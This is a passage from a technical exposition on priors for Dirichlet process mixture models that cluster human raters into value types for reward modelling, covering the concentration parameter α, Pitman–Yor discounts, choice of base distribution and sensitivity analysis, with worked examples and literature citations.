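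E[K] = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ α/(α + i − 1).

The first rater contributes 1, the second α/(α + 1), and the contributions keep shrinking. Replacing the sum with the integral of α/(α + x) from 0 to n gives a formula that is easier to use by hand:

E[K] ≈ α log(1 + n/α).

The approximation is always too low, by less than one cluster. This error hardly matters when α = 10, but with α = 0.1 and 1,000 raters the approximation gives 0.92 clusters, which is impossible. The exact value is 1.73. R-bloggers' *A Note on Antoniak’s Approximation for Dirichlet Processes* also warns that the approximation can be poor.

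Since one rater's opening a cluster is independent of another's, the variances add up too. Lee (2026), in *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, gives the total as

Var(K) = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ α(i − 1)/(α + i − 1)².

The table shows the exact prior mean of K, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| α | 100 raters | 1,000 raters | 10,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 (0.7) | 1.7 (0.8) | 2.0 (1.0) |
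| 1 | 5.2 (1.9) | 7.5 (2.4) | 9.8 (2.9) |
| 10 | 24.4 (3.9) | 46.7 (6.0) | 69.6 (7.7) |

With α = 1 and 100 raters, the prior probability of three to seven clusters is 83%, based on the probabilities that Escobar and West (1995) tabulate. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 raters, the prior probability that everyone belongs to one cluster is 48%.

The analyst cannot set the spread of K separately from its mean. Vicentini and Jermyn (2025), in *Prior selection for the precision parameter of Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, point out that as n grows, the distribution of K slowly approaches a Poisson distribution, which has only one parameter. A large α allows many types, but it also makes a small number of types very unlikely. With α = 10 and 1,000 raters, five clusters would be almost seven standard deviations below the mean.

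### The chance that two raters share a type

The prior probability that two raters share a type is 1/(1 + α), which is 91% when α = 0.1 and 9% when α = 10. Unlike the expected number of clusters, this probability does not depend on the number of raters, n.

An analyst can use this probability to check whether a value of α makes sense. Suppose the analyst believes the population has two types, split 60 to 40. Two random raters then share a type with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, which corresponds to α = 0.92. But with this α and 1,000 raters, the expected number of clusters is seven instead of two.

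The mismatch is worse with five equal types. Two random raters share a type one time in five, which implies α = 4, but with that α the expected number of clusters among 1,000 raters is about 23. To expect five clusters, we need α = 0.59, and then two raters share a type 63% of the time. The same belief therefore gives two values of α that differ by a factor of almost seven.

### Why the types are unequal

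The mismatch arises because a Dirichlet process favours uneven sizes, as in the earlier example with four raters. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components*, derive the distribution of sizes once the number of clusters is known. If s₁, …, s_K are the sizes listed in random order, then

P(s₁, …, s_K | K) ∝ 1/(s₁ s₂ ⋯ s_K).

α does not appear. It enters the probability of a grouping only through α^K and a denominator that depends on n, and both are the same for all groupings with K clusters. So α affects how many clusters there are, but no value of α makes a given number of clusters more equal.

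Under this formula, if 100 raters fall into two clusters, the smaller cluster has five members or fewer with probability 45%, while a split of 60–40 or closer has probability only 8%. For 1,000 raters in five clusters, the sizes 996, 1, 1, 1, 1 are about 320 million times as probable as five clusters of 200.

Lee measures the same tendency by the probability that a randomly chosen rater belongs to a type with more than half the population, which is (1/2)^α. At α = 0.59, where the expected number of clusters among 1,000 raters is five, this probability is 66%. An analyst who chooses α to match "about five types" has probably assumed one dominant type and a few small ones.

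This assumption may be reasonable for a panel with a mainstream view and scattered dissenters. It poorly describes a panel for which a developer has recruited equal numbers of raters from five countries because the developer expects them to disagree.

Miller and Harrison's alternative is a finite mixture with its own prior on the number of components. The weights have a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter γ, and a new rater joins cluster k with probability proportional to nₖ + γ instead of nₖ. When γ = 1, all combinations of sizes are equally probable for a given number of clusters. In the example with 100 raters and two clusters, the chance that the smaller one has at most five members falls from 45% to 10%. A larger γ favours more equal sizes.

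### Growth without limit

In the table, each tenfold increase in the number of raters, n, adds about 2.3α clusters. Korwar and Hollander (1973) proved in *Contributions to the Theory of Dirichlet Processes* that the number of clusters, K, divided by log n tends to α as n grows, so K increases without limit. The growth is slow, however, and with α = 1, raising the expected number of clusters from 7.5 to 15 would take about 1.8 million raters.

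Two teams that use the same α but recruit 1,000 and 10,000 raters from the same population should therefore expect different values of K. This is plausible if a type is a combination of views on many questions, because a larger panel will contain rarer combinations. But if raters disagree only over two readings of the word "helpful", recruiting more of them is no reason to expect a third type.

### The Pitman–Yor process

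The Pitman–Yor process changes both growth and sizes by adding a second parameter, a discount d between 0 and 1. Zito, Rigon and Dunson (2023), in *Bayesian nonparametric modeling of latent partitions via Stirling-gamma priors*, describe a family of priors that includes it, in which an existing cluster attracts the next rater in proportion to its size minus the discount. If i − 1 raters already occupy K clusters, rater i

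- joins cluster k with probability (nₖ − d)/(i − 1 + α);
- opens a new cluster with probability (α + dK)/(i − 1 + α).

Setting d = 0 gives back the Dirichlet process. With a positive d, every new cluster makes further new clusters more likely. When i raters are already seated and one more arrives, the quantity α + d·E[K] grows by a factor of 1 + d/(α + i). Multiplying these factors together gives growth in proportion to n^d, which is much faster than log n. With α = 1, the expected numbers of clusters are:

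| Discount d | 100 raters | 1,000 raters | 10,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.25 | 10.0 | 20.8 | 40.1 |
| 0.5 | 20.7 | 69.4 | 223.7 |

The discount reduces the weight of small clusters by the largest proportion. With d = 0.5, the weight for assigning the next rater to a cluster of one falls by half, while the weight for a cluster of 100 falls by half a percent. Many small clusters therefore stay small, and cluster sizes are even less equal than under a Dirichlet process. The Pitman–Yor process suits an analyst who expects many rare types, but it does not help one who expects five types of equal size.

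Within this family, an analyst who wants types of more equal size needs a negative discount, which also limits how many types there can be. If d = −γ, a cluster attracts new members in proportion to nₖ + γ, as in a finite mixture. The probability of a new cluster must then reach zero without turning negative, so α must equal Lγ for some whole number L, and the number of types can never exceed L.

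### When α is too small

Whether a wrong α does any harm depends on how clearly the raters' choices separate the types. The posterior from the previous section multiplies one factor of α per cluster by the factorials (nₖ − 1)! and the marginal likelihoods. We can calculate it exactly for small cases if we choose a convenient base distribution. Suppose every comparison is between a detailed and a short answer, and G₀ is a standard logistic distribution over the reward gap. The probability of choosing the detailed answer is then uniform between 0 and 1. If a cluster's members choose the detailed answer x times in N comparisons, the marginal likelihood of their choices is x!(N − x)!/(N + 1)!.

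Ten raters make five comparisons each. Eight of them choose the detailed answer four times out of five, and the other two choose it once. Compare the grouping that puts all ten together with the one that separates the two dissenters:

- The factorials favour one cluster, by 9!/(7! × 1!) = 72 to 1.
- The marginal likelihoods favour two clusters, by 161 to 1.
- The extra cluster brings in one factor of α.

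The odds in favour of separating the dissenters are therefore 161α/72, or about 2.2α. Separation is 2.2 times as probable as a single cluster when α = 1, but the single cluster is 4.5 times as probable when α = 0.1. Merging the groups gives all ten raters an estimated 67% chance of preferring the detailed answer, although two of them chose the short answer 80% of the time.

### When α is too large

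Now suppose ten raters share one reward function, which leads each of them to choose the detailed answer 80% of the time. If each rater makes five comparisons, there is a 45% chance that at least one of them chooses it no more than twice. Say one rater chooses it in two of five comparisons, and the other nine choose it in 36 of their 45.

The factorials favour keeping everyone together by 9 to 1, and the marginal likelihoods favour separating the unusual rater by 2.5 to 1, so the odds of separation are about 0.28α. With α = 1, a single cluster is 3.6 times as probable. With α = 10, separation is 2.8 times as probable, and K includes a "type" whose only member has the same values as everyone else.

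### When the choices overrule α

α enters these odds once for each extra cluster, whereas every comparison adds evidence. If the raters in the first example make ten comparisons each, with the same proportions of detailed and short answers, the odds in favour of separating the dissenters rise from 2.2α to about 900α. Even with α = 0.1, separation is now 90 times as probable as a single cluster. To merge the two groups, the analyst would have to set α to about 0.001. If a real minority makes clearly different choices, then, the model should find it even with a badly chosen α.

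Small spurious clusters are harder to get rid of. The prior odds that a particular rater has their own cluster while all the others share one are α/(n − 1), which becomes tiny as n grows. But any of the n raters could be the one alone, so the combined prior odds stay at about α however many raters are recruited.

Zito and colleagues simulated 800 points from four well-separated groups. Even with this large sample and clear separation, the most probable number of clusters depended on α. It was four, the correct number, when α = 1, but eight when α = 5.

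An inflated K can have causes other than α, though. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, found that Dirichlet process mixtures overestimated the number of clusters only to a limited degree when the model for each component was correct. When that model was wrong, both these mixtures and finite mixtures with a prior on the number of components could overestimate it considerably.

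With weak data, the estimate of K may reflect little more than the prior. Lee simulated a teaching programme whose effects on 100 schools were drawn from 5, 10 or 30 groups. When the estimate for each school was noisy, a common default prior on α produced an average of about 1.5 clusters in all three cases. With ten true groups, raising the prior expected number of clusters from five to twenty moved the posterior mean from 1.5 to 15. Estimates for raters who have made only a few comparisons are similarly noisy.

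One of Lee's real examples, a vocabulary checklist, uses a model very close to Bradley–Terry. The log odds that a person claims to know a word equal the person's ability minus the word's difficulty. For 500 people and 13 words, changing the prior on α moved the posterior mean of K from 4.4 to 6.7 but changed the ability estimates by only about 0.01 on the log-odds scale. Escobar and West saw the same pattern in the velocities of 82 galaxies, where raising α from 0.5 to 2 increased K markedly but did not detectably change the predicted distribution of velocities. Good predictions are therefore not evidence that the analyst has chosen the right α.

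### Choosing α from a believed number of types

The simplest way to choose α is to state an expected number of clusters and solve the formula for E[K] to get α. The equation has no closed-form solution, but E[K] increases with α, so a numerical search can find α. An analyst who expects five clusters needs α = 0.95 for 100 raters, 0.59 for 1,000 and 0.43 for 10,000.

Vicentini and Jermyn object to this dependence on n because an analyst's beliefs about a population should not change when more people join the sample, and a model meant for growing datasets should not need a new prior each time. They recommend basing α on the sizes of the types, which do not depend on n. In one of their examples, the analyst gives α an equal chance of being below 1, between 1 and 2, or above 2. They choose these boundaries because the likely pattern of the first two stick-breaking weights changes there. The Gamma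 distribution that matches these beliefs has shape 1.81 and rate 1.04.

Lee accepts the objection for data that accumulate, but defends using the expected number when the study design fixes the number of units. In reward modelling, a researcher who surveys one panel of 500 people can reasonably ask how many types to expect among them, while a company that adds raters every week would do better to start from the sizes of the types.

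Either way, working out what the chosen α implies for the other quantity is worthwhile. Few people have a firm opinion about α itself, but most would notice if their prior put two thirds of raters in one type.

### Putting a prior on α

An analyst who is unsure about α can give it a prior, usually a Gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, whose mean is a/b. This widens the prior on K, because uncertainty about α adds to the spread K has when α is fixed. In the simulation with four groups, Zito and colleagues also tried two priors on α with very different means. One implied about 7 clusters before seeing the data and the other about 26, but the posteriors for K were similar.

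Escobar and West used a Gamma(2, 4) prior on the concentration parameter for the galaxy data, and Zito and colleagues treat it as a default. This prior implies an average of 3.2 clusters for 100 raters, 4.4 for 1,000 and 5.5 for 10,000.

Lee's method finds a Gamma prior on α that matches the analyst's expected value for the number of clusters, K, and their uncertainty about it, but some combinations have no match. For 100 units and an expected 6.5 clusters, a fixed α of 1.39 already gives K a variance of 4.5, and uncertainty about α can only increase it. An analyst who is 80% sure that K lies between 3 and 10 can use Gamma(6.82, 4.82), but being 95% sure of that range requires a variance of about 3.2, which no prior on α can provide.

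A prior on α does not solve the problem of unequal sizes. In another of Lee's examples, the analyst expects five clusters among 50 units, with moderate uncertainty. The prior that matches these expectations gives a random unit a 50% chance of belonging to a majority type. Lee's compromise lowers this chance to 40% but raises the expected number of clusters to 5.9, and lowering it to 25% raises the number to 7.5. An analyst who wants both five clusters and no dominant type has to give up one of these or use a different model.

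A Gamma prior on α with both parameters close to zero is a common way to express ignorance, but it strongly favors a single type. Vicentini and Jermyn prove that as the two parameters approach zero, the prior probability of a single cluster approaches 1. With a = b = 0.01, there is a 92% chance that α is below 0.01, and at α = 0.01 a panel of 1,000 raters has a 93% chance of forming one cluster.

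Completely flat priors on α or log α fail for a different reason. They do not integrate to a finite total, and neither does the posterior when every rater has a separate cluster. Vicentini and Jermyn also derive Jeffreys' prior, which follows from a standard rule for choosing a prior without subjective input. It does integrate to a finite total, but it centres K at about n/2, which is about 500 value types among 1,000 raters.

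### What the grouping reveals about α

Once α has a prior, the sampler must update it along with the grouping. Suppose for a moment that we know the grouping. The raters' choices then depend on their clusters' reward functions and not on α, so they carry no further information about it. Bayes' rule needs only the prior on α and the probability of the grouping. The factorials in that probability do not involve α, so they cancel when we rescale the total to 1. This leaves

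p(α | grouping, choices) ∝ p(α) × α^K / [α(α + 1) ⋯ (α + n − 1)],

which depends on the data only through K and n. Two clusters of 500 raters lead to the same posterior for α as one cluster of 999 and a single dissenter. However equal the types turn out to be, α cannot adapt to that fact.

The likelihood in this expression is largest when the expected number of clusters equals the actual number. With five clusters among 1,000 raters, it peaks at α = 0.59, with a standard error of about 0.3. Even a panel this large provides little information about α because it gives only one value of K, so the prior on α still matters.

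Escobar and West found a simple way to draw α from this posterior when the prior is Gamma(a, b). The product in the denominator is awkward, but its reciprocal is proportional to

(α + n)/α × ∫₀¹ η^α (1 − η)^(n−1) dη.

They treat η as an extra unknown and sample it too. For a given η, the posterior for α becomes a mixture of two Gamma distributions. After each sweep over the raters, the sampler adds these steps:

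1. Draw η from a Beta(α + 1, n) distribution, using the current α.
2. Calculate the odds (a + K − 1) / [n(b − log η)].
3. With the probability that corresponds to these odds, draw the new α from Gamma(a + K, b − log η). Otherwise, draw it from Gamma(a + K − 1, b − log η).

With the Gamma(2, 4) prior, 1,000 raters, five clusters and a current α of 0.5, η averages about 0.0015. At that value, b − log η is 10.5, and the odds of drawing the new α from Gamma(7, 10.5) rather than Gamma(6, 10.5) are 6 to 10,500, so the sampler almost always uses Gamma(6, 10.5), which has a mean of 0.57. The next sweep uses the new α to reassign the raters, and the resulting K feeds into the next update. Finding more clusters therefore tends to raise α, which makes new clusters more likely.

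Zito and colleagues propose a prior that makes the update more transparent. Their Stirling-gamma distribution, in the version designed for n raters, has a density proportional to

α^(a−1) / [α(α + 1) ⋯ (α + n − 1)]^b.

The expected number of clusters is exactly a/b, which must lie between 1 and n. Observing a grouping with K clusters changes a to a + K and b to b + 1. With a = 5 and b = 1, the prior carries as much weight as one earlier panel of the same size that split into five types. If the current panel splits into eight, the expected number for another panel of that size is (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5.

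This version of the prior changes with n, so removing one rater from a model for 1,001 raters does not give the model for 1,000. Zito and colleagues consider this a limitation for generalising to a population, but less of one for clustering a fixed set of raters. In their tests on 500 points from two, four or six groups, two Stirling-gamma priors and Gamma(2, 4) all gave the correct number of groups the highest posterior probability. The exact form of the prior seems to matter less than having one at all. Ascolani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a prior on α can make the inferred number of clusters converge to the true one.

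## What the base distribution assumes about values

The base distribution G₀ determines what a new type can value, because every new type's reward function is a random draw from it. If G₀ rarely produces reward functions that favour short answers, a type that prefers short answers has a low prior probability.

G₀ also affects how readily the model adds a new value type. In the assignment rule, a new cluster's weight is α times the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over G₀. An analyst who widens G₀ to allow for a broader range of values can lower this average and make new types harder to find.

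### The price of a new type

Suppose the reward depends on one feature, length in hundreds of words, with weight θ. A rater makes 20 comparisons in which one answer is 100 words longer than the other, and picks the longer answer 15 times. The probability of these choices is

σ(θ)¹⁵ (1 − σ(θ))⁵.

An existing type that is indifferent to length has θ = 0 and gives the choices a probability of (1/2)²⁰, or 0.95 in a million. The best-fitting weight, θ = log 3 ≈ 1.1, gives them 13 in a million. But a new type gets credit only for the average over G₀. If G₀ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, numerical integration gives these averages:

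| τ | Types that pick the same side at least 99% of the time | Marginal likelihood, per million | Relative to the indifferent type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0% | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 96% | 0.069 | 0.07 |

With τ = 1, a new type explains the rater almost four times as well as the indifferent type does. With τ = 100, the indifferent type explains the rater 14 times as well as a new type does, even though G₀ still allows the best-fitting weight. Most weights drawn from the wide distribution are values such as 60 or −90, under which a rater would almost never go against their preference, and this rater did so five times. Once τ is large, the marginal likelihood under a new type is roughly (6.9/τ) × 10⁻⁶, so doubling τ halves the chance of a new type relative to the existing ones. The new type and the indifferent type explain the rater equally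 well near τ = 7.

If the indifferent type has five other members and α = 1, the rater has a 43% probability of starting a new type when τ = 1 and a 1.4% probability when τ = 100. Shi, Martens and colleagues (2019) warn against a vague G₀ for this reason in *Low Information Omnibus (LIO) Priors for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*. A very dispersed G₀ looks uninformative but amounts to assuming that all the data belong to one cluster.

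The penalty compounds with the number of features. Suppose the rater also makes 20 comparisons on formality and 20 on humour, and again splits each set 15 to 5. With τ = 1 for every feature, a new type is 53 times as probable as one that is indifferent to all three. With τ = 100, the indifferent type is about 2,700 times as probable as a new one. More evidence on each feature can overcome the penalty. If the rater makes 60 comparisons on length alone and prefers the longer answer in 45 of them, a new type is nearly eight times as probable as the indifferent one even when τ = 100.

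### A scale that is too wide or too narrow

A wide G₀ penalises raters with a real but moderate preference and favours those with a rigid one. It assumes that raters almost never waver, which fits someone who picks the longer answer all 20 times. The marginal likelihood of those choices rises from 0.0065 when τ = 1 to 0.49 when τ = 100. The model easily creates a new type for such a rater, but it merges raters with moderate preferences into the closest existing type.

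The rigid rater's reward is then badly distorted. Twenty choices out of 20 are compatible with any large weight, so the estimate depends on G₀. The posterior mean of θ is 2.2 when τ = 1 and about 82 when τ = 100. This one type would dominate any average of rewards across types.

When the scale τ is too small, every new type is nearly indifferent. With τ = 0.1, a new type has almost the same marginal likelihood as the indifferent type, so a rater's choices barely affect the assignment. At τ = 0, all types have the same reward function and the posterior for K is the prior that α implies, so an analyst could report a number of types that doesn't depend on the raters' choices.

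A narrow scale also pulls the estimated rewards towards zero, most strongly for types with few members. For example, the members of a type might each make 20 comparisons and pick the longer answer 75% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the most probable weight predicts a rate of 51% if the type has one member, 62% if it has 20 and 73% if it has 200. Large groups provide enough evidence to overcome the prior, but a minority of a few raters would appear to have almost no preference.

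### A wrong centre

An analyst who expects most people to like longer answers might centre G₀ on θ = 1 instead of 0 and keep τ = 1. The rater who picks the longer answer 15 times out of 20 then has a marginal likelihood of 6.0 in a million, up from 3.6. A rater who picks the shorter answer 15 times has 0.97 in a million, barely more than under the indifferent type. Although both raters are equally far from indifferent, the odds of getting a new type rather than joining the indifferent type are six times as high for the one who prefers longer answers. Raters who don't fit the analyst's expectation are therefore more likely to be merged into types that don't describe them.

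Centring every weight on zero also assumes something about values, because it makes a type that prefers false answers as plausible as one that prefers true answers. Where nearly everyone agrees, a nonzero centre is more accurate and avoids putting half of G₀'s probability on values that hardly anyone holds. A nonzero centre is riskiest for contested features, where the analyst's idea of a typical rater may only describe the majority.

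### Features wrongly taken as independent

Choi and Kim use a product of separate normal distributions, one for each reward feature. Under this G₀, learning that a type dislikes hedging gives no information about whether it dislikes disclaimers, although the two attitudes probably go together.

Suppose the weights on hedging and disclaimers each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across types, with a correlation of 0.5, but G₀ treats them as independent. A rater makes 20 comparisons on each feature and chooses against it in 15. The correct G₀ would give these choices a marginal likelihood 1.5 times as high as the independent G₀ does. If the rater instead chooses against hedging but for disclaimers by the same margin, the independent G₀ gives a marginal likelihood 1.8 times too high. The model is therefore too slow to create a type for a coherent outlook and too quick to create one for an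 unusual combination, which may be noise. Both factors grow when an outlook covers many features.

Redundant features cause a different problem by widening the prior. If ten features all measure length and each has an independent weight with standard deviation 1, their combined weight has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. The marginal likelihood for the rater in the first example then drops from 3.6 to 2.0 in a million. With 100 such features, it drops to 0.68 in a million, and the indifferent type becomes the better explanation. An analyst who thought τ = 1 was moderate would have unknowingly chosen a very wide prior on length.

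### Values outside the support

The support of G₀ is the set of rewards possible under the prior. MacEachern (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian methods*, illustrates the danger of too narrow a support with a coin whose probability of heads has a uniform prior between 0.4 and 0.6. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the posterior settles near 0.6, and more tosses cannot move it to 0.7.

The same thing happens with a uniform G₀ for reward weights between −1 and 1, which allows a choice probability of at most 73% for a one-unit difference. The model would estimate 73% both for a type that picks the longer answer 80% of the time and for one that picks it 95% of the time, so it would tend to merge them. Enough data eventually correct the estimate under a narrow normal distribution, but no amount can move it outside the uniform distribution's range, so the model misrepresents the raters with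 the strongest preferences.

According to *Posterior consistency of Dirichlet mixtures of beta densities* (2008), a base distribution G₀ that covers the whole parameter space gives the Dirichlet process a large support too. A normal distribution over reward weights therefore allows every combination of weights, but it only covers rewards that the chosen features can express. *On posterior contraction of parameters and interpretability in Bayesian mixture modeling* (2019) distinguishes two errors that can occur together. The true population may lie outside the prior's support, or the model for each component may have the wrong form. A reward head that lacks a feature for political slant, as in the earlier example, has the second problem, and widening G₀ will not fix it.

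### How α and G₀ interact

Because α multiplies the marginal likelihood, we cannot tell from a single rater's assignment which factor is wrong. For a rater whose choices determine θ fairly precisely, the marginal likelihood is roughly proportional to the density of G₀ near the best-fitting weight. If G₀ is a wide normal distribution over d features, that density is proportional to 1/τᵈ. With one feature, raising both α and τ from 10 to 100 therefore hardly changes the result. With three features, doubling τ has about the same effect as dividing α by eight.

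Local mass is the product of α and the density of G₀ around the relevant values. *Minimally informative prior distributions for non‐parametric Bayesian analysis* (Bush, Lee and MacEachern, 2010) uses it to define a limiting version of the Dirichlet process for analysts with little prior information. *Local-Mass Preserving Prior Distributions for Nonparametric Bayesian Models* (Lee, MacEachern and colleagues, 2014) tests priors that keep local mass steady when an analyst makes the base distribution arbitrarily wide. These priors had few drawbacks and gave more stable clusters than traditional ones, which made estimates and predictions more stable too.

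Adjusting α by hand until the number of types looks right is less safe. Suppose a developer uses τ = 100, finds suspiciously few types and raises α from 1 to 52. The rater who chose the longer answer 15 times now has the same new-type weight as with α = 1 and τ = 1, so the problem appears solved.

If a type with θ = 3 and 20 other members already exists, a rater who chose the longer answer all 20 times has a less than 0.1% chance of opening a new type when α = 1 and τ = 1, but a 77% chance when α = 52 and τ = 100. The correction that helped moderate raters therefore tends to split firm raters who agree with one another. It also implies about 157 clusters among 1,000 raters before any data, and a 5% chance that the next rater belongs to an unseen type with extreme values.

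Estimating α from the data does not solve this problem and may make it worse. The posterior for α depends on the choices only through K, so a wide G₀ that merges types also lowers the estimate of α, which makes new types even rarer.

### Learning G₀ from the raters

A hierarchical model puts priors on the centre and scale of G₀, and the sampler updates both after each sweep using the current clusters' rewards. If the clusters have length weights of −1.2, 0.3 and 1.5, a τ of 100 becomes very improbable. In their mixtures of normal distributions, Shi and colleagues put priors only on the parameters that govern spread. They fix the centre of G₀ at zero because they have already recentred and rescaled the data.

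The amount of evidence about the base distribution G₀ depends on the number of types rather than the number of raters, because each type's reward function is a single draw from G₀. A type with 900 members counts no more than a type with one. Even if we knew the reward weights of five types and the centre of G₀ exactly, a 95% confidence interval for the scale τ would run from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. The priors on the centre and scale therefore matter when there are only a few types.

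McAuliffe, Blei and Jordan (2004), in *Nonparametric empirical Bayes for the Dirichlet process mixture model*, go further and estimate the whole shape of G₀. They alternate between two steps. In the first, they draw groupings and component parameters with Neal's Algorithm 8. In the second, they place a small smooth bump on each cluster's parameter, average the curves over the draws to get the new G₀, and update α so that the prior expected number of clusters matches the posterior average.

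The simulations tested the method on 500 observations, with a true G₀ that was normal, heavy-tailed, skewed or two-peaked. A single normal distribution would misrepresent the last three, and an analyst would need a two-peaked G₀ if types tended to be strongly for or strongly against something. The method worked best when α and the number of observations were not too small. That makes sense, because 500 observations contain about 24 clusters on average when α = 5 but only seven when α = 1. Estimating G₀ this way is therefore hard when a reward model's raters fall into only a handful of types.

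*PEBS* (2026) uses data from individual raters to calibrate reward models, where raters use a 0–100 scale in different ways. It shrinks each rater's estimate towards the population by an amount that the data determine, a method called partial pooling. Setting G₀ from individual raters would provide many more data points than setting it from types, but it would count each type once for every rater in it. If 95% of raters have weight 0 and 5% have weight 2, a normal distribution fitted to the raters has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.44. The minority's weight is then more than four standard deviations from the mean, so the model will tend not to give it a type of its own.

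MacEachern's analysis of baseball batting averages shows both the value of pooling and its limits. He used 18 players' first 45 attempts to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Treating each player separately gave a total squared error of 0.0857. Shrinking everyone towards the overall average reduced it to 0.0267, and a Dirichlet process mixture with α = 1 and a uniform G₀ reduced it to 0.0251, of which about 0.012 was unavoidable noise.

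He then reversed some players' records, counting failures as successes, so that a minority differed sharply from the rest. Simple shrinkage performed worse as he reversed more players, up to half, because it pulled two opposed groups towards the same middle. The Dirichlet process mixture still did well. Shrinking towards a common centre works poorly for people with opposite values, even when it improves predictions for a population that mostly agrees.

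### Heavier tails

A heavy-tailed G₀ keeps most types near the centre but gives extreme ones more probability. Changing G₀ from a normal distribution with τ = 1 to a Cauchy distribution with scale 1 reduces the marginal likelihood for the moderate rater from 3.6 to 2.6 in a million. For the rater who chose the longer answer all 20 times, the same change raises it 15-fold, from 0.0065 to 0.098.

Cauchy tails can also make the posterior mean infinite. This happens when a type's choices all favor the same sign for a weight, because the likelihood then stays close to 1 however large the weight becomes. A reward averaged over posterior samples would then not converge. A t distribution with more than one degree of freedom keeps the mean finite, and one with four or five still has much heavier tails than a normal distribution.

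### Priors on choice probabilities

Few people could estimate the standard deviation of a reward weight directly, but many could estimate how often different kinds of people would choose the longer of two answers. If an analyst believes that 95% of types would choose the longer answer between 10% and 90% of the time, then 95% of the weights should lie between −2.2 and 2.2, which gives a standard deviation of τ = 1.12.

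The method of Shi and colleagues has a similar purpose. It rescales the data using an investigator's rough values for the median and 95th percentile, then applies a ready-made prior. Shi and colleagues checked this prior by drawing 100 components and 20 complete distributions from it and judging whether they were varied enough. A reward modeller can do the same by drawing a few dozen types from G₀ and checking which answers each type favours. If almost every type predicts the choice in every pair with certainty, the scale is too wide.

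For a single feature, the simplest base distribution is the standard logistic from the earlier two-answer examples, which makes every choice probability equally likely. It gives the moderate rater a marginal likelihood of 3.1 in a million and the perfectly consistent rater 1/21, or 0.048, so it works reasonably well for both.

With many features, each weight must be small to keep choice probabilities reasonable. If two outputs differ by one unit in each of 100 features, the reward gap has a standard deviation of 10τ. To keep it at 1.12, the analyst must set τ = 0.112 for each feature. G₀ then assumes that every type has small weights on all the features. A rater who cares only about length, with a weight of 1.1, is almost ten standard deviations from the centre. Under this G₀, a 15 to 5 split in 20 comparisons on length has a marginal likelihood of 1.07 in a million. A heavy-tailed distribution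 with most weights near zero suits such raters better, but it is harder to sample from.

### Sensitivity analysis

The most direct check is to refit the model with other plausible base distributions. An analyst might halve and double τ, move the centre, and try a t distribution, running each variant once with α fixed and once with α adjusted to keep the local mass steady. If K stays at three in every fit, it does not depend on those choices. If K ranges from two to nine, the analyst should report that range, along with the pairs of raters who share a cluster in every fit.

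A sensitivity analysis requires several full sampling runs, and it covers only the assumptions about G₀ that the analyst thought to vary. Comparing the fits by predictive accuracy alone would not be enough. McAuliffe and colleagues note that a wrong prior for G₀ may have little effect on predictions but a considerable effect on the estimate of G₀. They also point out that setting G₀ from the observed data without a sensitivity analysis is in effect empirical Bayes, in which the analyst estimates the prior from the same data and then treats it as known.

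### Base distributions for neural reward models

In a neural reward model, the parameters usually have no meaning that an analyst could hold beliefs about. With a linear reward head on a frozen language model, a normal G₀ over the weights implies that the reward gap between outputs A and B has mean 0 and standard deviation

τ × ‖φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)‖,

where the double bars denote the length of the vector of feature differences. G₀ therefore assumes that people have stronger preferences between outputs that the language model represents as more different. This may be wrong, since two long essays on unrelated subjects can matter less to a rater than one changed word in medical advice.

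τ also has no meaning apart from the features. Multiplying every feature by ten has the same effect as multiplying τ by ten. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* treats the features as known and shared by all human types, which is convenient for theory, but in practice a developer chooses the network, the layer and the scaling. Length or politeness may also influence hundreds of features at once, and then the problem of redundant features returns. Rescaling the features so that typical reward gaps are sensible is a necessary first step, though it doesn't make the directions equally relevant to human values.

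Defining G₀ over rewards instead of weights makes the assumptions easier to inspect. In Abbasnejad's Gaussian process, a kernel measures how similar two items are, and this determines how closely their rewards are related. A linear head with normally distributed weights is a special case, whose kernel is τ² times the dot product of the two outputs' features. Abbasnejad fits separate kernel settings for each community by maximising its marginal likelihood, because a full Bayesian treatment would require too much computation. One community can then be sensitive to price and another to engine size. But the method may be biased against opening a new community, because only the existing communities' priors have been tuned to their members.

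Putting a normal G₀ on all the weights of a neural network is harder to justify. A random draw is an untrained network, whose rewards reflect nobody's values. Swapping hidden units also changes the weights without changing the reward function, so distances between weights are a poor measure of differences between types. A developer could centre G₀ on the weights of a reward model trained on all raters and let each type deviate from it. New types would then start with sensible rewards, but the pooled model mostly reflects the majority, which recreates the problem of the wrong centre.

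Another approach first learns a small space of values. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, build on reward factorization, which gives each user weights on a few shared reward functions. Their model isn't a Dirichlet process mixture, but it requires the same choice of prior. It uses a mixture of normal distributions, one per shared reward function, instead of a standard normal distribution over users, and learns the positions of these distributions from all users. This helps when individual data are scarce, as in the PRISM dataset, where users have 5.7 conversations on average. On three benchmarks, the method predicted preferences better than all the alternatives they tested, for both familiar and new users.

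A learned prior of this kind could serve as G₀, and its few dimensions would limit the compounding penalty. *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* offers some theoretical support because, under certain conditions, the class probabilities inferred by its hidden-variable model converge to those of an ideal observer as the number of yes-or-no answers grows.

The mixture prior gives each of the few shared reward functions equal weight, regardless of how many users it suits. A user's weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, so the model can represent someone who dislikes formality only if some combination of the shared functions rewards informality. If few of the training users had that preference, the shared functions may not include it, in which case the user's values lie outside the support of G₀.

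## How many comparisons per rater the inference needs

A mixture model infers types from patterns within each rater's answers, so the number of comparisons per rater, m, limits what it can infer, however well the analyst chooses α and G₀.

### One comparison per rater

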